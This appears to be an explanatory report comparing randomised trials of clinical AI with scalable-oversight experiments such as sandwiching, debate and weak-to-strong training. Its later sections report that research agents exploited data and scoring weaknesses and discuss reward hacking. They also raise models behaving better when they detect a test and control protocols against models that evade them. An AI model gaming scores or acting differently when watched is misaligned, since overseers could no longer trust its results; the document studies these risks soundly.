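This is the most striking result in the field, partly because the warning gave doctors so little to act on. Doctors can confirm a weak heart with an ultrasound, but they have no test to confirm that a patient will probably die within 90 days, so they have to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. The researchers wrote that exactly how the warnings reduced deaths was still unexplained (quoted in HCPLive, 2024). Closer monitoring could plausibly save lives, but without a known mechanism it is hard to predict whether the result would hold in a hospital that already monitors its patients closely. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular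 Care* adds that several of the researchers had a financial interest in the system. An independent repeat at other hospitals would be very valuable.

Treatment speed is easier to improve. The same cardiovascular review describes a trial with 43,234 patients in which a model alerted doctors to ECG signs of a major heart attack. In the emergency department, the median time from arrival to reopening the blocked artery was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 without. A cardiologist can usually see such a heart attack on the ECG, so the model mainly made an ordinary check happen sooner.

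### Language-model advice in clinics

Trials of language models have given less encouraging results. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o at 16 Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health. Clinical officers there see patients on their own after a three-year diploma. The researchers randomised 103 officers rather than individual patients, because an officer who learned something from the model could also use it with later patients. The model checked notes during each visit, as in the earlier study at Penda, and officers could ignore its warnings.

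The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and coming to harm. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the estimate was uncertain, ranging from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because some clinics contributed more patients to one group than the other. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the control group, so an unusually high failure rate there would make the model look worse than it was.

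The trial neither showed a benefit nor ruled one out. Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, an ambitious target for advice that officers could ignore. Co-author Bilal Mateen estimates in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The model clearly improved the notes. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher when officers had its help. In the earlier Penda study of nearly 40,000 visits, Korom and colleagues reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But reviewers in both studies relied on the notes, and clinicians can learn to write better notes from a model's comments without improving the patient's care.

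Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found direct evidence of this gap at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a plan for each, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards the physician compared the health worker's two plans in random order, without knowing which one had the model's help. (A software error spoiled the random order at first, so this comparison covers 491 patients.)

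The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in them. The model led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for urinary infection and anaemia that came back negative. The health workers did not detect significantly more disease.

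The model's suggestions about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. The workers followed about a third of all suggestions, and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought the plan closer to the physician's. Physicians might choose better, since the workers had less training and said they would have referred 77% of these patients to a physician.

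In Kenya, by contrast, the officers seem to have underused good advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe to some degree in 42. Officers followed it fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573, and the panel thought their response justified in just 284. However, the panel had not examined the patients, so it could have missed advice that fit the notes but was wrong for the patient because the notes omitted something important. The Nigerian physicians could catch this kind of error.

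A randomised trial using written cases has also produced a null result. In the early experiment with 50 physicians, access to GPT-4 barely changed their scores. An accuracy study would have reported only the model's own, much higher score, from which a hospital could not have judged whether giving its doctors access was worthwhile.

### Models and clinicians that change

A trial tests one version of a model, and developers often replace it before the results appear. MASAI used Transpara 1.7, but version 2.1 was available to clinics from December 2024, more than a year before the interval cancer results. The Kenyan trial ended in July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before the results came out in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues therefore describe their result as a benchmark for its time and expect newer models to do better.

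A newer version of an AI system can be better on average and still do worse than the old one for some patients. In Larsen and colleagues' Norwegian data, version 2.1 gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. But 11 of those cancers dropped from a score of 10 to a lower one, so under MASAI's rule one radiologist would have read those mammograms instead of two. In three of the 11 cases, both radiologists had rated the mammogram at least moderately suspicious, so a single reader would probably have noticed something.

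Version 2.1 did no better overall on the 200 interval cancers, giving 89 of them a score of 10, compared with 90 for version 1.7. It also gave that score to more of the mammograms that had led to false alarms (31.4%, up from 25.2%), so it might cause radiologists to call back more healthy women. But the study used stored images, so it couldn't test what radiologists would have done with the new scores.

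The way clinicians use an AI system can also change with experience. In MASAI's first analysis, of about 80,000 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 with standard reading. For the remaining 26,000 women, the rates work out at about 7 and 4.5. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the system and perhaps came to trust it more. This may partly explain the widening gap, but the control group's rate also fell, so chance probably contributed.

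### Other places and rare harms

Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that MASAI involved one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Eleven of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 mammograms a year. The share of women who get two readers may also differ elsewhere. Version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 7.2% of the Swedish mammograms but 10.1% of the Norwegian ones, which were taken on another manufacturer's machines and came from women who were older on average.

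The saving in radiologists' time depends on having a second reader to drop, and South Korea's programme normally uses only one reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a study there in which AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women without significantly changing how many women were called back. AI-STREAM was not a randomised trial, and the system added to the radiologist's work instead of replacing any of it.

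Trials are also weak at finding rare harms. Reviewers in Kenya attributed none of the serious adverse events to the model. With no such event among 4,693 patients, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,600 at 95% confidence. At that rate, a clinic network with 500,000 visits a year would have about 300 serious harms annually. The uncertainty is larger still, because patients who share an officer aren't independent cases and because a reviewer may not recognise that bad advice contributed to an injury.

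AI can also harm a small group of patients even when a trial's overall results are good. In MASAI, radiologists found more cancers of most types with AI than without it, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which are often hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could be due to chance, and it would take a much larger trial to find out.

### Building trials into routine care

A trial can enrol large numbers of people by running inside a screening programme, as MASAI did. The researchers described the trial in the ordinary invitation letter and let women opt out. Only 172 of 106,106 did, so the participants were nearly the full population the policy would affect. Software assigned each mammogram to a group, and the regional cancer registry supplied diagnoses. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

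This works best where a programme invites everyone and a registry records every cancer. An ethics authority must also accept opting out in place of written consent, and its approval is easier to get when a radiologist still reads every mammogram than when AI clears them alone. However quickly women joined, researchers still had to wait two years to count their interval cancers.

A staged rollout, or stepped-wedge trial, suits hospitals that have already decided to adopt an AI system. Every hospital starts with ordinary care and eventually switches to AI, on a date the researchers choose at random, so staff don't have to use two procedures side by side. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions a trial of this kind in acute stroke care at four specialist centres.

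The weakness is that most of the AI-supported patients come later than the control patients. If stroke care is improving anyway, researchers can credit the system with improvements it did not cause. They can adjust for a trend that all the hospitals share, but four hospitals are too few to check whether they share it. Also, if the software were updated halfway through, the last hospitals to switch would never use the version that the first ones tested.

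A screening programme could instead keep randomising women after it adopts AI, assigning them to the current version or its replacement whenever the developer issues an update. This would test each version with real radiologists, but the developer would have to keep both versions running. Two versions of one system will also usually differ less than AI-supported and ordinary reading do, so comparing their interval cancer rates would require even more women than MASAI did, and the developer would probably issue another update before the trial finished.

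## Scalable oversight experiments compared with the clinical evidence

A randomised trial can show whether patients do better when clinicians rely on a model, even if nobody can check its individual predictions. AI safety researchers rarely have comparable outcomes to measure. Instead, they usually pick questions whose answers they already know, hide the answers from a weaker judge, and test whether a procedure helps the judge find them. So far these procedures have mostly been used in the laboratory. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

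### Sandwiching

Sandwiching is named for a model whose ability on a task lies between that of non-experts and experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues tested it in 2022, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025). Non-experts use the model to do a task they can't do well alone, and experts who took no part then grade the results. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures success by how small the gap is between what non-experts and experts achieve when each group supervises the model.

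The Nigerian trial by Abaluck and colleagues had nearly a sandwiching design, with community health workers as the non-experts. Physicians who read only the notes preferred the plans revised with the model's help, while those who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. If nobody had examined the patients, the trial would have looked like a success. A sandwiching result therefore depends on how much the experts know about each case as well as on their skill.

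Sandwiching also needs experts who can do the task. No cardiologist could grade answers about which ECGs come from patients with weak hearts using the ECGs alone, although researchers could check those answers with ultrasound.

### Debate

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, decides which is right. The hope is that each system will expose the flaws in the other's case, so that the judge can recognise a correct answer they could not have found alone.

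In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran one of the larger tests, with 507 human judges. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, a judge might decide whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. The judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Other judges instead questioned a single copy that argued for one statement, which is called consultancy.

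| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Debate, several judges with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

Debate raised the accuracy of individual judges from below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to slightly above it. That is still far short of what a clinician would want before acting on a prediction. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

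*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone reviewing a single system's answer at work is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy experiment. Most clinicians who use AI are in this position. But experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a hospital would soon abandon a system that was wrong so often. The weak results for consultancy therefore show how poorly people resist a persuasive adviser who is wrong, but not how well they would do with a reliable one.

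The debate study closest to medicine used disputed claims about COVID-19. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, even when they began with strong opinions. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better.

Debate seems to help only under certain conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of models on code and logic problems, with one model proposing an answer and another criticising it. The judge did better with debate than with consultancy in three pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of accepting them on trust. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit, so a single critique gave most of the improvement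 with less work.

The need to check claims limits what debate could do for clinicians. For the patient with lupus, a critic could have pointed a busy doctor to the entry in the record. But if two models argued about whether an ECG came from a weak heart, they would be describing a pattern the cardiologist can't see, and the cardiologist could only decide which model sounded more convincing. Debate is therefore more promising for predictions that clinicians don't have time to check than for those they can't check at all.

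Oversight also gets harder as the difference in ability grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) used Elo scores, the chess rating system, to estimate how often weaker models could successfully oversee stronger ones. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent would score about 91%. At that gap, the estimated oversight success rate was 51.7% for debate, but only 10.0% for spotting malicious code that a model had hidden in a program. Both rates fell further for stronger systems. These estimates come from curves fitted to games between models, so they are better evidence of the trend's direction than of the success rate in any real task.

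Researchers also use debate to train models, with a judge's verdict as the reward. The risk is reward hacking, in which the model learns to win the judge's approval without being right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate reduced this problem and that extra turns helped more when the judge was weaker. A weakened judge given a reply from each side and a final rebuttal was nearly as accurate as a normal judge without the rebuttal.

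### Training a strong model on weak labels

Weak-to-strong training addresses a different problem, which is how people could train a system to do something better than they can do it themselves. Burns and colleagues introduced the standard experiment in 2023, using a small model in place of the human supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out its three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples, with some mistakes.
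2. Train a large model on those imperfect labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

gap recovered = (large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model).

If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 70% with weak labels and 80% with correct ones, the weakly labeled large model has recovered half of the 20-point gap.

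*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on medical data after a change in conditions. In one test, the small model learned from tissue slides at some hospitals and then labelled slides from another. In a second, it learned from Indian medical exam questions and then labelled American ones. The table compares these tests with one on ordinary photographs in which conditions stayed the same.

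| | Small model | Large model, weak labels | Large model, Jeon's method | Large model, correct labels | Gap recovered with plain weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% | 3% |
| Exam questions, new country | 25.7% | 27.6% | 27.7% | 36.4% | 18% |
| Photographs, same conditions | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% | 61% |

The large model reached 97.9% on the new hospital's slides when trained on correct labels, so the small model's labels must have limited it. Jeon and colleagues' method uses several small models and learns which to trust, starting from examples on which they all agree. It helped with the slides but recovered only about a fifth of the gap.

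*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) did much better by discarding doubtful labels. It trained a small program to predict from a weak model's internal activity whether each of that model's labels was right, then trained a strong model only on the labels the program rated highest. On general knowledge questions, the weak model scored 52.6%. The strong model already scored 79.4% before this training and reached 87.1% after it, compared with 87.0% when trained on correct labels. However, the program needed correct labels from a similar set of questions to learn from, and it became less reliable when the type of task changed.

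Hospitals could use the same idea when they train a model on radiologists' opinions, but they would need scans with biopsy results to learn which opinions to keep. If they have enough biopsy results, they can train the model on those instead, as developers of ECG models did with ultrasound results.

AI agents have also started researching this problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave nine Claude agents five days to improve weak-to-strong training on a set of chatbot preferences. The agents recovered 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers who spent seven days adjusting existing methods. When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Some agents also exploited patterns in the data or weaknesses in the scoring, in ways the researchers had not predicted.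 Wen and colleagues recommend testing such ideas on entirely new datasets, which is similar to external validation of medical models.

### A physician who reviews the AI's consultation

The fullest clinical counterpart to these experiments is g-AMIE, a version of Google's conversational system AMIE that leaves every medical decision to a physician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The system questions the patient by text, while a second program screens each of its replies and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient. The system then writes a clinical note with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads and edits the note and the message, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

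The study used 60 invented cases, which actors played by text chat. Each actor went through the same case with g-AMIE, with one of 20 recently qualified primary care physicians, and with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians had to follow g-AMIE's rules, so they too could not give advice during the conversation. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the notes without knowing their source, and other physicians then rated the results.

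| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

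The figures for correct diagnoses come from an automated grader built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model that powered g-AMIE. But the grader had the right diagnosis for each case, and the physician raters also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses.

The reviewing physicians could check the note against a full transcript of the conversation. In one case, g-AMIE's note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and included an argument that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A physician who read only the note might have found the argument convincing, but the transcript contained the missing symptom. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected invented or misremembered details.

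But the reviewers could not examine the patient, ask the patient questions, or order a test before deciding. They also depended on g-AMIE to have asked the right questions, since a symptom that never came up would not be in the transcript. g-AMIE covered more of the important warning signs than the clinicians did, 64% compared with 52% or less. If reviewers needed information that was missing from the transcript, they could only request another consultation.

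The reviewers' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses better in four of the 60 cases and worse in 13, perhaps partly because the diagnoses were already good and left less room for improvement. The edits did improve its follow-up recommendations. Reviewers accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, but independent raters thought 43.3% had not received appropriate edits. A high acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer has caught the errors, just as a high override rate is poor evidence that clinicians are careless. The study included no deliberately planted dangerous mistakes, so it couldn't measure how often reviewers would miss one.

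Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% as long as a physician's full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, one physician could handle about 1.7 times as many patients, not counting time for follow-up consultations. That would be useful to a clinic, but it is a modest gain for a method meant to let a few people supervise a great deal of AI work. Reviewers also found the editing mentally demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

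In Google's own summary, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Stutz and Harris (2025) warn against concluding that g-AMIE is better than clinicians, because the procedure was designed around the strengths of AI and the clinicians had no training in it. Some of g-AMIE's limits may be temporary, as Google has since built a research version of AMIE that can see and hear patients and guide them through a physical examination by video.

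*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) later tested AMIE with real patients in Boston, using a more realistic reference standard, the final diagnosis in medical records checked eight weeks after each visit. AMIE's list included that diagnosis in 90% of cases. AMIE's and the physicians' diagnoses were of similar quality, but the physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. However, the physicians had received AMIE's list before the visit, so it may have influenced both their own diagnoses and the final one in the record. A silent trial would have avoided this problem by withholding the list from the physicians.

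### How the two kinds of evidence differ

The main advantage of clinical evidence over laboratory experiments on scalable oversight is that a biopsy, a scan or the patient's later health often shows what the right answer was. The experiments usually get the right answer from people who already know it. This works for testing an oversight procedure, but no one will know the answer when an AI system does something beyond any expert. The only evidence that the procedure will work then is its success on questions with known answers.

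Hospitals also see many similar cases. MASAI compared two ways of reading mammograms in more than 100,000 women, while Carro and colleagues had 100 pairs of statements and the g-AMIE study had 60 cases. With large numbers, researchers can randomise patients and detect small differences. AI companies could do something similar for routine work, for instance by randomly assigning changes to their software to different kinds of review and counting the faults that appear over the next six months.

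Laboratory experiments have the advantage that researchers can make a model argue for a wrong answer and measure how often the judge accepts it. A clinical trial shows only how clinicians respond to the mistakes the model happens to make. If a new version makes rarer but more persuasive mistakes, the old trial gives little idea of how clinicians will respond to them.

### Where medicine is a poor guide

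A narrow imaging model responds only to the image, so it gives a mammogram the same score in a trial as in ordinary screening. A general model also reads instructions, files and messages, any of which may reveal that it is being tested, and it could behave better when it detects a test. Its test results would then overstate how well it behaves otherwise. Scores can also mislead even if a model hides nothing. Wen and colleagues' agents found ways to raise their scores that did not reflect better research.

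Some AI safety researchers therefore design control protocols, meant to limit damage even if a model deliberately tries to evade them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that developers have begun applying such techniques to working AI agents, but nobody has yet demonstrated a full safety argument based on them. Clinical trials offer little help here, because a drug or a mammography model does not try to defeat the people testing it.

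Other AI tasks happen only once. If an AI system proposes a new way to train its successor, there may be too few similar proposals to judge from their results how much to trust this one. A doctor treating a rare disease has the same difficulty, but can usually try a treatment, watch the patient and change the treatment if needed.

MASAI's designers could accept a small increase in interval cancers, and the screening service could have gone back to two readers if the results had been bad. But if an AI agent destroyed a company's records and their backups, the company couldn't recover them. To be 95% confident that the chance of a disaster in the next 1,000 tasks is below 1%, a developer would need about 300,000 tests without a disaster. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the real tasks and that the system behaves the same way in both.

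### Two readings of the medical evidence

On an optimistic reading, medicine shows that people can oversee a system they don't understand by checking its results. Researchers found that radiologists using the Swedish screening system could safely drop many second readings, without having to explain how it scored mammograms. In Taiwan, fewer patients died when doctors received warnings that nobody could fully explain. AI companies could likewise put more effort into measuring what happens after people accept an AI system's work, and less into making each answer look convincing to a reviewer.

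On a more cautious reading, those results hold only if conditions stay much the same. The Toronto kidney model failed because of a change in file format, and weak-to-strong training recovered almost none of the performance gap when the tissue slides came from a new hospital. Hospitals cope with such failures because they can test the model again, switch it off and treat most of the patients it missed. A general AI system, however, may face new tasks every day, and its developers may replace it every few months.

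The optimistic reading fits repeated tasks with quick results and tolerable errors, which probably include much of the routine work AI systems do now. The cautious reading is more convincing for the tasks that scalable oversight is ultimately meant for, where experts can't supply the answer and waiting for the outcome may be too dangerous. Those tasks need methods such as debate, which are meant for judging an answer before anyone acts on it.

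Medicine could still provide a demanding test of scalable oversight methods such as debate. Radiologists could judge debates about old scans that their colleagues had read as normal, including some from patients later diagnosed with cancer. Their judgments would be checked against what happened to the patients rather than against another expert's opinion. If debate didn't help radiologists identify the patients with cancer, it would be hard to justify relying on it for questions whose answers will never be known.
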